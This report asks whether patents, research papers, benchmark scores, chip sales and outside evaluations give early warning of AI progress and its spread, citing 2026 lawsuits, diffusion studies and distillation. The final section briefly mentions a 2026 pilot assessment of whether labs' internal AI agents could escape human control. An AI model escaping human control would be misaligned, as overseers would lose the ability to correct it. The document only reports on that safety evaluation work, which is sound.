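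Patent holders outside the industry are now suing AI companies. In July 2026 the University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a nonprofit that licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic over two neural-network patents. Brittain, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the suit was thought to be the first patent case against the company, although GreyB's *Yonce v. Openai, LP* lists Anthropic among the parties to a patent case filed in October 2025. Quinn (2026), in *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation*, reports that Many Worlds 2T Innovations has sued OpenAI over five patents. In November a Texas company sued Anthropic over patents on attention, according to Law360's *Anthropic Accused Of Infringing AI Attention Patents*. PatSnap's *MITII v. OpenAI* describes a four-patent suit against OpenAI, partly about the Sora app, that the court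 dismissed for good after 119 days.

*US lawsuit against Anthropic highlights hidden value in aging AI patents* (Ritti, 2026) describes the patents in the Tennessee case as widely cited and part of one of the world's most influential neural-network patent families, though the foundation had never enforced them before. If a court found that Anthropic's products use them, that would be some evidence that citation networks can give early warning, because the patents were prominent in the network long before the products existed.

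The connection between the university's patents and language models looks thin so far. The university's laboratory works on brain-inspired computing, including networks that communicate in spikes as nerve cells do, according to The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents*. Language models work quite differently. The suit focuses on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Hetzscholdt's *AI’s intellectual property reckoning* reports that the complaint treats the messages passed between the agent's components as synapses. A plaintiff has to argue from what it can observe, which here is the product's structure, not the training of the underlying model.

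The attention case shows that filing dates can also mislead. *Flinn AI Technologies has sued OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a post whose analysis ChatGPT wrote, reports that Flinn asserts the same five patents against both companies, and that all five issued in 2025 from applications dating back to August 2015 and January 2016, before the Transformer paper. A database organised by earliest filing date would therefore place these patents ahead of the Transformer, as though they had given warning of it. But US applicants can keep an application alive for years by filing continuations, each with new claims, as long as the original description supports them. The ten-year gap suggests that Flinn's patents came about this way, in which case its lawyers could have written the claims after attention had become the basis of a large industry. Anyone using old filing dates as evidence of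 foresight should check when the claims were written.

### Fewer details in papers

Laboratories have also cut back on what they publish. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and training method, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month delay for generative AI papers it considered strategic.

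Unpublished research also leaves gaps in patent citation networks. Google's Transformer patent cites almost entirely scientific papers, which applicants and examiners could cite because researchers had published them. A patent applicant in 2026 can't cite another laboratory's unpublished training method, or its own if it wants to keep the method secret. Links between important ideas are then missing even when some of the ideas are patented.

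### A low share or a moving one?

Patent counts can still show the trend in invention when companies patent only a small share of their inventions. Suppose a group of companies makes 1,000 inventions in the first year and 10 per cent more each year after that. The table shows how many patents they file if they always patent 5 per cent of their inventions, if the share rises to 15 per cent, and if it falls to 3.5 per cent.

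| Year | Inventions | Patents, steady 5% | Patents, 5% rising to 15% | Patents, 5% falling to 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 1,100 | 55 | 88 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,210 | 61 | 145 | 48 |
| 4 | 1,331 | 67 | 200 | 47 |

If the share of inventions that are patented stays steady, patents grow by a third, the same as inventions, even though 95 per cent of inventions are missing from the patent data. If the share rises, patents quadruple. If it falls, patents decline slightly even though inventions are growing.

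Low patenting rates should affect the MIT method less than a simple patent count, because the method uses the average centrality of a field's patents, not their number. If companies patented a random 5 per cent of 1,000 inventions, the average over those 50 patents would have a standard error of about 0.04. An error of that size would shift the estimated K by roughly 30 per cent, which is tolerable by the method's standards.

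The work that laboratories patent isn't a random sample of what they do. As a hypothetical example, a laboratory's product features might build on patents with an average centrality of 0.6 and its training methods on patents averaging 0.8. Ignoring the correction factor, the MIT equation gives a K of 0.29 for the features and 1.0 for the training methods. If the laboratory patents only the features, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than three, and collecting more patents of the same kind wouldn't correct it. Actual citations suggest that the concern is real. PatentVest finds that OpenAI's patents cite Microsoft 96 times, IBM 76 times and Google 70 times, which suggests a portfolio that builds heavily on established business software.

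Only a small share of frontier AI work is patented, and that share is unstable. OpenAI went from no filings of its own to 49 patent families in a few years, but only after several of its best-known advances, so its patent series begins with a change of policy. Anthropic has about one family of its own despite being at the frontier for years. If it started patenting at Google's rate, the number of frontier AI patents would jump without any change in what anyone could build.

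It is reasonable to trust the wider totals more, because thousands of organisations file AI patents, and if each changes its habits for its own reasons, the changes should partly cancel. Companies such as IBM have had patent departments for generations and probably change slowly. But the SoftBank campaign was large enough to distort a national series by itself, and court decisions and patent office guidance affect all US filers at the same time, so their effects don't cancel. Only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so one company's policy decision can dominate the data there.

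A yearly survey could distinguish changes in invention from changes in filing policy. Researchers would ask each laboratory roughly what share of its new methods it had patented, published or kept secret, as Arundel and Kabla, among others, did for manufacturers. Laboratories might refuse or give flattering answers. Alternatively, researchers could follow Fontana and colleagues by listing each year's important AI advances and searching for patents on them. This would not require the laboratories' cooperation, but the list could only include advances they had disclosed.

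Without such a check, changes in patenting policy will keep looking like changes in technology. If the lawsuits of 2026 persuade OpenAI and Anthropic to file more patents for protection, most of the new applications will become public in 2028, and a forecaster could easily mistake them for a surge of invention.

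## Can patents show how AI spreads between firms, industries and countries?

Patents might show where AI spreads next even if they are a poor record of what frontier laboratories invent, but "spread" can mean several things. Inventive work spreads to banking when a bank patents a new way of detecting fraud with AI. Use spreads when the bank buys a chatbot for its staff. Capability spreads when a laboratory releases a model that can do what only a rival's model could do a year earlier. Of these, only the bank's fraud patent necessarily appears in the patent record.

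### New inventors and new fields

*Inventing AI* (2020), a report by the US patent office, measured how widely AI invention had spread across technologies and inventors. It counted AI as having reached one of the more than 600 subclasses in the patent classification scheme if the office granted at least two AI patents in that subclass that year. AI had reached about 10 per cent of subclasses in 1976 and more than 42 per cent in 2018. One example is a University of Minnesota patent for judging visibility in fog, rain or snow with a video camera, which falls in the subclass for analysing materials. The share of each year's patent recipients who had at least one AI patent that year rose from 1 to 25 per cent over the same period.

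The share of subclasses probably exaggerates the change. It counts a subclass with two AI patents the same as one with two thousand, and the office granted several times as many patents in 2018 as in 1976. If 1 per cent of a subclass's patents involve AI, the subclass has about a one-in-four chance of reaching two AI patents when it gets 100 patents a year and about a nine-in-ten chance when it gets 400. The share of inventors largely avoids this problem, but both figures depend on the office's own classifier, which Fang and colleagues found to be wrong about most of the patents it flagged.

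The office also compared branches of AI by how many subclasses each had reached. Planning and knowledge processing had spread fastest. Natural language processing was in the slowest group, at close to 10 per cent of subclasses in 2018. The study appeared in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT brought language models to the general public, so the ranking would have been a poor forecast of which branch people would use most.

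Fang and colleagues, whose data run to 2023, describe a less even spread. They tracked the share of new US AI patents from outside the ten locations that had the most AI patents in 1976 to 1980. It rose from 28 per cent in 1981 to about 48 per cent in 2010, then barely changed. In China, the share from outside the ten leading cities of 2000 to 2004 roughly doubled, from 13 to 26 per cent, and was still rising when the data ended. In both countries, AI patents are more concentrated in the early centres than other patents are.

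Ownership is concentrated too. The top 1 per cent of US owners held just over half of the country's AI patents at the peak in the mid-2010s. AI can still be reaching ever more organisations, as the patent office reports, because many firms can file one or two patents while a small group files most of them.

Patents are informative about this kind of spread, and few other sources cover so many fields for so long, but the delay is considerable. The office's study used patents granted up to 2018 and appeared in late 2020, while Fang and colleagues used grants up to 2023 and published in April 2026. Because patents take time to be granted, the newest inventions in these studies were roughly four to seven years old when the results were published. Counting published applications instead could cut the delay to about a year and a half, which is tolerable for something as gradual as AI's arrival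 in materials testing or farm machinery.

### Who cites whom across borders

Patent citations might show which countries learn from which. *Exploring the patterns of international technology diffusion in AI* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. But a country with more patents will receive more citations even if nobody prefers its work.

Fang and colleagues adjust for this by dividing citations by the number of patents available to cite:

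reliance on foreign work = (citations to foreign patents ÷ foreign patents available) ÷ (citations to domestic patents ÷ domestic patents available)

A value of 1 means that inventors cite foreign and domestic patents at the same rate. The table uses made-up numbers, including 8 million US patents and 4 million Chinese patents available to cite.

| Citing patents | Citations to US patents | Citations to Chinese patents | Reliance on foreign work |
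|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, AI | 24,000 | 30,000 | 0.40 |
| Chinese, other | 16,000 | 40,000 | 0.20 |
| US, AI | 160,000 | 4,000 | 0.05 |
| US, other | 160,000 | 8,000 | 0.10 |

In the first row, Chinese AI patents make 3 citations for every 1,000 US patents and 7.5 for every 1,000 Chinese ones, a ratio of 0.4.

The invented numbers follow the pattern that Fang and colleagues found. Chinese AI patents draw on US work more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while US AI patents draw on Chinese work less heavily than other US patents do. The imbalance is largest in algorithms and data-intensive areas and smaller in hardware. Citations in both directions have become more intensive since about 2005, so Fang and colleagues see no sign that the two countries' AI research is separating. Stanford SCCEI's brief on the paper, *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, describes China's dependence on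 US work as continuing and deepening.

Some of the imbalance could come from language, since US examiners and attorneys are less likely to search Chinese documents than their Chinese counterparts are to search US ones. But that should affect all US patents, so it can't easily explain why AI patents differ from the rest.

A more awkward problem is that the formula adjusts for each country's total number of patents, not its number of AI patents. In 2014 AI made up about 15 per cent of patents granted in the United States and 3 per cent in China. Suppose those shares held for all earlier patents, and AI inventors cited AI patents at random, regardless of country. Chinese AI patents would then score 0.15 ÷ 0.03, or 5, and US ones 0.2. The same kind of asymmetry would appear even if no inventor preferred US work. Chinese inventors would still rely on US work, but because there was more of it.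 The two shares had converged at about 20 per cent by 2023, so this effect should fade. If the imbalance lasts, it will be better evidence of a US lead in ideas.

Fang and colleagues also use citations to study whether knowledge passes between sectors within China, but they seem to misread their results for AI. They score how readily private firms cite each type of patent owner, adjusted for size and scaled so that the scores add up to 1. In AI, the scores are 0.467 for other private firms, 0.321 for state-owned enterprises and 0.212 for universities and research institutes. If private firms had no preference, each score would be 0.333, so they cite each other more than chance would predict, and universities and institutes considerably less. Fang and colleagues instead add the last two scores to get 0.533 and conclude that private firms build more on the state sector than on each other, but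 with no preference those two scores would add up to 0.667. State patents may still be useful, but these scores don't show that private firms favour them.

These results describe the sources inventors used several years ago, because most of the applications behind the 2023 grants predate ChatGPT. They can't show whether Chinese work on large language models now depends on US patents or other US work.

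### From patents to company talk and job advertisements

Researchers need documents from outside the patent system to find out whether people use a technology. In *The Diffusion of Disruptive Technologies*, Bloom, Hassan and colleagues (2021) tracked vocabulary from patents in about 200 million online job advertisements and 321,373 earnings calls, the quarterly conversations between a listed company's executives and its investors.

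They began with some 17 million two-word phrases in about three million US patents, and deleted every phrase that appeared in a large sample of English from before 1970. They kept only phrases whose patents had together received at least 1,000 citations, adjusted for field and year, which left 35,063. Of these, 305 appeared in more than 100 earnings calls and had become at least ten times as common there since 2002. After removing vague phrases and adding close synonyms, they grouped the remaining phrases into 29 technologies and found 13 million advertisements that mentioned them.

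The sorting gives a rough measure of false alarms. Someone watching highly cited patents for new vocabulary would have had to sift more than 100 phrases for each one that became a growing topic among companies. About 43 per cent of the phrases never came up in a call. Many of the others were no doubt useful in some narrow trade, or already familiar by 2002.

Bloom and colleagues date a technology's arrival in business to the year when the share of companies mentioning it reached a tenth of its peak. For patents, they use the year when the technology's share of all patents reached half its peak.

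| Technology | Arrival in patents | Arrival in earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bispecific antibodies, drugs that bind to two targets | 1999 | 2012 |
| Machine learning and AI | 2005 | 2015 |
| Computer vision | 2006 | 2008 |
| Autonomous cars | 2012 | 2014 |
| Mobile payment | 2007 | 2007 |
| Cloud computing | 2011 | 2008 |
| Smart devices | 2010 | 2005 |

Patents led calls by ten years for AI. Of the 29 technologies, 13 were already common in calls when the record began in 2002, which leaves 16 with usable dates. Patents came first for ten of those, calls for four, and two were ties. The median lead was only a year and a half, and if the patent dates are filing dates, the publication delay would cancel it out.

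Both dates also depend on peaks that nobody could have known at the time. An analyst in 2005 could not tell that AI's share of patents had reached half of what it would be a decade later. The date for earnings calls is also provisional, because the data end in 2019. If the share of companies mentioning AI has since risen to five times its 2019 level, a tenth of the new peak would be half of the old one, and AI's arrival would move to some year after 2015.

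The patent date depends heavily on the rule used to set it. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the project, extended the method to 1,286 technologies. It dates each one to the first year in which it had 100 patents, weighted by citations, and then grew by at least 10 per cent a year for five years. Under this rule machine learning emerged in the early 1990s, more than ten years earlier than in the first version. Because the rule requires five years of growth, nobody could have applied it to machine learning until around the end of the decade. An alert in 2000 would still have come about 15 years before companies began to discuss the technology widely, too early to help anyone decide when to act.

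Patents did better at showing where the jobs would be. For each technology, Kalyani and colleagues identified pioneer locations, the urban areas that together accounted for at least half of its early patents. For machine learning these were New York, Seattle, San Jose and San Francisco. They then divided each area's share of the technology's job advertisements by its share of all advertisements, so a city with 6 per cent of the advertisements mentioning a technology and 2 per cent of all advertisements scores 3.

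Among the technologies that companies discussed most, pioneer locations scored 1.08 higher than other places in the year a technology emerged, and the advantage shrank by about 0.03 a year. At that rate it would last 34 years. Across all 1,286 technologies, the advantage took 45 years to disappear for jobs in occupations where most people have degrees, and 31 years for jobs in occupations where few do. The 2021 version, which covered 29 technologies, estimated an average of about 16 years, so the durations are very uncertain. Both versions found that the advantage lasted for years, and a city planner could have acted on that finding because the early patents were public long before most of the hiring.

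Job advertisements also showed changes that patents would miss. Bloom and colleagues found that as advertisements mentioning AI multiplied, the share for occupations that usually require a degree fell. Online and mail-order retail advertised for AI skills more than any other industry, relative to its size. But advertisements can also miss a technology's spread, as Kalyani and colleagues acknowledge, because employers stop mentioning it once it becomes ordinary, just as they no longer ask for experience with electricity.

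### What adoption figures show

Patents overstated how far AI had spread through the US economy in 2018, though they correctly indicated the kind of firm that used it. A quarter of US inventors with new patents that year had one involving AI. In *AI adoption in America*, McElheran, Li and colleagues (2024) found that fewer than 6 per cent of the 850,000 firms in a Census Bureau survey from the same year used any of five AI-related technologies. Weighted by employment, the figure was about 18 per cent, because most very large firms used some AI.

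Patents are published too slowly to track the more recent spread of AI. In December 2025, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, reported that 20 per cent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI that year, up from 13.5 per cent in 2024. If any of those businesses applied in 2025 for patents on their uses of AI, patent offices would publish most of the applications between mid-2026 and mid-2027.

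Patents are an even worse guide to AI adoption when comparing countries. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), Microsoft estimated that 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United States ranked 24th, at about 28 per cent. The exact ranking is uncertain because Microsoft bases its estimates partly on its own products, but no plausible correction would make it match the ranking by AI patents. The Emirates file few AI patents, while the United States files more than any country except China. People can buy access to AI models wherever the inventors live, so a country can use AI widely without inventing much of it.

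Surveys and usage records also have gaps, since companies interpret questions about AI differently and small samples miss local patterns. *Technology Mapping Using WebAI* (2022) instead uses the text of company websites to map which firms work with 3D printing, how heavily and in what role. Websites cover firms that have nothing patentable to protect, and researchers can read them again whenever they need a new map. Sources like these track the spread of use faster and more directly than patents do. Patents can still play a minor role by hinting at which industries are adapting AI to their own products.

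### Copying an ability without a patent

A second developer can match the first by inventing the same thing, reading about it, or hiring people who know how to do it. Another way is distillation. The second developer sends a large set of prompts to the first developer's model through its public interface and saves the answers, including any working the model shows. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers. The new model can acquire much of the stronger model's skill at those tasks, although its developer learns nothing about how the stronger model was built.

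AI abilities can spread between companies cheaply and very quickly. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions with step-by-step solutions from one of Google's Gemini models and used them to train an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model scored higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Alibaba had already trained the open model on an enormous amount of text, so the 26 minutes added only a last step. But that step made the difference on these tests, and it passed from Google's model to Alibaba's without either company doing new research.

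Muennighoff and colleagues published what they did, but a company that does the same in private need not tell anyone. A patent citation network has no way to record it, because citations refer to documents, and a saved set of answers from a rival's model isn't normally one. Even a patent on a distillation technique need not name the model that supplied the answers.

Governments now treat distillation as an important way for AI capability to move between countries. The November 2026 Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* cited an unnamed US official who said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks that July. Distillation is common and not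 in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors.

Each side has an interest in its own version, since the US official's account supports tighter controls and the developers' account credits Chinese engineers. Patents can't settle the disagreement. If distillation were the whole explanation, Chinese developers could have caught up without citing any more US patents, and an analyst relying on citations might credit domestic research. The rise in citations that Fang and colleagues found doesn't help either, because it concerns patents granted by 2023 and doesn't measure the use of model outputs.

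Even when a rival does learn the method behind a new ability, it can't have learned it from a patent application if it catches up within a year, because the application would normally still be secret. Patent counts can also mislead about which country is ahead. China granted nearly four times as many AI patents as the United States in 2023, yet in 2026 the officials and developers who spoke to Reuters were still discussing how Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones.

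## Do papers, model releases and tests give earlier warning than patents?

The officials and developers who judged how far Chinese AI had caught up compared models rather than patents. Forecasters can do the same, and can also use other public records, such as research papers, chip makers' sales reports and, since early 2026, outside evaluations of several companies' models before release.

| Signal | What it records | When outsiders see it | How it can mislead | Forecasting record |
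|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Inventions that owners choose to protect | Usually 18 months after filing, with citations years later | Secrecy, filing campaigns, changes of policy | Ranks technologies by speed, but misses recent changes |
| Preprints | Work that researchers choose to post | The day they post it | Laboratories hold back important methods, and wording changes | Good at predicting which terms will appear together, weak on which topics will grow |
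| Paper citations | Work that other researchers refer to | Months after posting | Fashion and famous authors | Orders topics fairly well, but gets the size of changes badly wrong |
| Model releases and benchmark scores | What a finished model can do | On announcement or release, often months after training | Worn-out tests, unreleased models | Trend forecasts have recently been too low |
| Chip sales and data-centre capacity | Resources for training and running models | Within months of a sale | Totals don't show how companies use the chips | Fits past progress, little tested on the future |
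| Evaluators' access to unreleased models | What models can do inside a company | Months after the tests, if companies agree | Voluntary, occasional and partly redacted | Too new to have one |

### How patents connect to papers

Patents cite papers, so researchers can link the two records. For *Reliance on Science by Inventors* (2020), Marx and Fuegi collected these citations from both the front pages and the text of patents. Citations in the text once made up 80 per cent of the total and now make up less than 40 per cent. They cover a wider range of dates, places and subjects than front-page citations, and applicants are less likely to recycle them from one patent to the next. Marx and Fuegi repeated two published studies that had used only front pages and found that leaving out the text understated the link between science and invention. Their dataset, *Reliance on Science* (2024), has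 citations through 2023 and lists patent-paper pairs, in which a patent and a paper describe the same discovery.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) measured how far patented inventions are from science. They counted the fewest citation steps between patents and research papers, using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. A patent that cites a paper is one step from science. A patent that cites no papers but cites that patent is two steps away.

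"The Dual Frontier" (Ahmadpour and Jones, 2017) found a citation chain back to a paper for 61 per cent of patents, and a chain forward to a patent for 80 per cent of papers that had been cited at least once. The chains were usually two to four steps long. Computer science was among the fields closer to patents, and mathematics was among the most distant. Google's Transformer patent cites about thirty papers directly, which puts it one step from the research.

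Even the single step from a paper to a patent that cites it can take many years. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) examined patents that cite research on human-computer interaction, or how people use computers. The cited papers were 10.5 years old on average, and that average has been rising. Papers that examiners added were about 6 years old, and those that inventors added were nearly 12. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024), papers on the responsible use of AI took more than eight years on average to reach a patent, but far less time to reach a public code repository.

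These averages don't mean that a forecaster gets ten years of warning. A patent can cite a classic old paper alongside one from last year, and neither study covers the methods used to train frontier models.

Patent-paper pairs give a fairer comparison, and the filing rules set rough limits on the gap between the two publication dates. If a company files just before it posts a paper, its application will be published about 18 months after the paper. If a US inventor posts first and uses the full one-year grace period, the gap can reach 30 months. If a company holds the paper for six months after filing, as Google DeepMind reportedly does with some work, the paper still comes out a year before the patent application. The application would come out first only if the company held the paper for more than 18 months or never published it.

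A patent occasionally draws attention to science that researchers have neglected. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) studied 99 papers that scientists ignored for years and then began to cite heavily. The first patent citation typically came two years before scientists' citations surged. But the median paper received it 14 years after publication, and the study included only papers that were eventually recognized, so it doesn't measure false alarms. In AI, Li and Bu found that only about one in 250 papers cites a patent.

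*Hyperspherical Semantic Trajectory Analysis* (Bin Ramli, 2026) seems to show patents leading papers. It compares quarterly counts of 20,000 AI papers and 10,000 US patent records, and finds that patents peak four and a half years before papers for language models and eight years before for neural network layers. But both series cover only about ten years, so an eight-year shift leaves less than three years of overlap. The paper counts also swell in 2026, which Bin Ramli attributes to how the source database was indexed. Bin Ramli limits the result to this sample, and it is much weaker evidence than the dates of individual inventions.

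AI papers are a better warning of AI patents than patents are of papers. Publication alone is still weak evidence that anyone will build on a paper. Citations help because they arrive much sooner for papers than for patents. The recent AI papers in *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) received an average of 5.6 citations in their first year.

Matching texts could link patents to papers faster still. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) compares how well eight language models predict which papers a patent cites from its title and abstract. A good model could connect a new patent to the relevant papers even if the applicant had listed none. However, the test counts every uncited paper as unrelated, so it would penalise a model for finding a real connection that the applicant left out.

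### Forecasting AI research from papers

If papers come out before patents, a forecaster might use them to predict later papers. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) turned 143,000 AI papers into a network of 64,719 concepts, linking two concepts if a title or abstract mentioned both. Ten methods then received 10 million pairs that were unlinked one, three or five years before 2021 and ranked them by how likely researchers were to link them by 2021.

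Each method was scored on the chance that it ranked a pair that became linked above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The best methods scored 0.93 for new links and more than 0.995 for pairs that would appear together in at least three papers. They relied on hand-chosen features of the network, such as how many neighbours a concept had.

A score of 0.93 still means many false alarms, because only 1 to 3 per cent of the pairs became linked. If 2 per cent became linked, a method that caught half of them and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest would give about two false warnings for every correct one.

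The backtest also used some hindsight. Krenn and colleagues took their concepts from papers up to 2020, so the list for an earlier year contained terms that no paper had yet connected to anything. The 2019 network had 1,247 such terms, and a real forecaster would not have known that they were about to matter. The links can also be trivial. The best-connected concept in 2011 was "experimental result".

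Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, tried to predict which new links between concepts would be important, as measured by citations. They trained a neural network on the development of concept pairs in optics and quantum physics from 2016 to 2019, then tested it on 2019 to 2022. It scored above 0.9 in most tests, but most pairs are easy to rule out because they never appear together in a paper and so receive no citations. The score fell to about 0.67 when Gu and Krenn kept only pairs that researchers later linked and tested whether the network could separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. Out of some 694 million unlinked pairs, the network ranked "renewable energy" with "cancer cell" highest for the future, which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

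Ajith and colleagues came closer to testing early warning by forecasting how much each of 202 AI topics' share of all AI papers would rise or fall. They used papers from October 2023 to September 2024 to forecast the following year, when reasoning models were taking off. They scored the forecasts by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than assigning every topic the average change.

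| Basis of the forecast | R² | Correlation with the actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of past paper counts | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Standing of the topic's authors, by their citation records | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Citations to the topic's papers | −2.37 | 0.61 |

Citations ranked the topics best, but their estimates of how much each topic would change were far off. Similarly, patent centrality in the MIT work ranks technologies more reliably than it predicts their rates of improvement. Even the best forecast of topic changes explained only 17 per cent of the variation, over a single year. The methods were simple, and Ajith and colleagues expect better ones to improve on them.

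Language models can read the papers themselves, which may provide information that counts don't. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave several models the papers on a topic up to a cutoff date and asked for five research ideas. Another model then judged whether papers from the next few months matched any of the ideas. When a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, worked from a short summary of the field, at least one of its ideas matched in 95 per cent of cases. The figure for the larger GPT-4.1 was 76 per cent.

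The smaller model probably wasn't better at forecasting. Li and colleagues found that its ideas were broader, and with an average of 313 later papers on each topic, a vague idea had many chances to match one. The models may also have seen some of the later papers in training. All of them are well behind the current frontier, but *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested newer models on scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 and reached the conclusion in its title.

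### Model releases and benchmark scores

Benchmark scores measure capability directly, unlike papers and patents. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 72 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in open-source software. A year earlier the best score had been 4.4 per cent. Lovely (2025) points out in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the following weeks, while headlines suggested that AI was slowing down. Anyone who followed the scores could have seen the jump on the day of the announcement, months before the public could use the model.

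Tests become less useful over time, however. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, because models had seen some of its problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct answers. A score near the top of such a test is weak evidence of whether progress continues, so forecasters have to keep switching to harder tests and linking the results. METR's time horizon partly addresses this problem. Forecasts that extend its trend have been too low recently, but forecasters could discover the error within weeks, when the data needed to check a patent forecast made at the same time would not yet be available.

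Model releases also rank countries differently from patents. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that China leads in AI publications, citations and patent grants, while the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 to China's 35. American patents have higher impact, so weighting patents by citations would remove part of the difference between the two rankings. Model counts are a better guide to who can build strong systems, although they depend on a judgment about which models are notable.

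### Chips and data centres

Companies have to buy chips and build data centres before they can train larger models, so this spending should precede the capability. The spending is also hard to hide. Stanford HAI notes that frontier laboratories have stopped reporting the size of their models, but that outsiders can still estimate how much computing their training used.

Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, and reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025. Its chart starts at 0.05 million in early 2022, which would imply nearly fivefold growth a year. The early figures probably leave out many chips, which would make early growth look faster than it was.

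Sales of new chips are a more current indicator. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Over the same period, METR's time horizons began to double faster, so a forecaster who relied only on the growth in chip sales would have wrongly expected a slowdown.

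Chips bought in the 2023 boom may have produced the faster progress of 2025 and 2026, which would make chip sales a leading indicator by about two years. If so, progress should slow soon, because sales have grown more slowly since the boom. But laboratories also got more from their chips by finding better algorithms and training methods, which sales figures don't measure.

Totals also don't show how the chips are used, since a company can use the same hardware to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Counting data centres is even cruder. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, but many of them have little to do with AI.

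Papers don't seem to predict the computing used to train AI models. Bin Ramli tested whether quarterly growth in the number of papers on eight topics helped to predict the largest amount used to train a model, and found no significant relationship for any topic. The test used only about forty quarters of data, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship.

### Models that stay inside the laboratories

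Every public record except chip sales depends on a laboratory deciding to disclose something. Acharya and Delaney report in *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini spend months in internal use before release, partly for safety testing. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months. Acharya and Delaney expect companies to hold models back more as the models become useful for AI research, because selling access would help competitors catch up.

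When the essay appeared, time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that pace, keeping a model internal for six months would leave the public record behind by a factor of 1.8, and the 18 months before a patent application becomes public would leave it behind by a factor of about 6. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, those factors are 3.2 and about 32.

Acharya and Delaney wanted the US government to require more transparency about internal models and to extend its voluntary evaluations to earlier stages of development. Outside access has since improved, though through the nonprofit METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that they use internally, which ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's staff had access to the companies'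 most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). METR published the results by June, so the public learned about these models within months. It carried out another exercise between August and October, and now lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with.

AI companies have mostly become less open about how they train their models. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time of several of their most resource-intensive systems. OpenAI did release its pretraining-loss record in November 2026, and Anthropic published its own figures in December, but both companies chose what to release and when.

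Companies also choose whether to give evaluators access, and METR designed its pilot to assess whether AI agents could escape human control, not to measure how fast models were improving. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, however, proposes analysing how much AI automation is speeding up the growth of capabilities inside a company. If companies agreed to this analysis and let METR publish it regularly, forecasters could see a change in the pace of progress before the resulting models were released.
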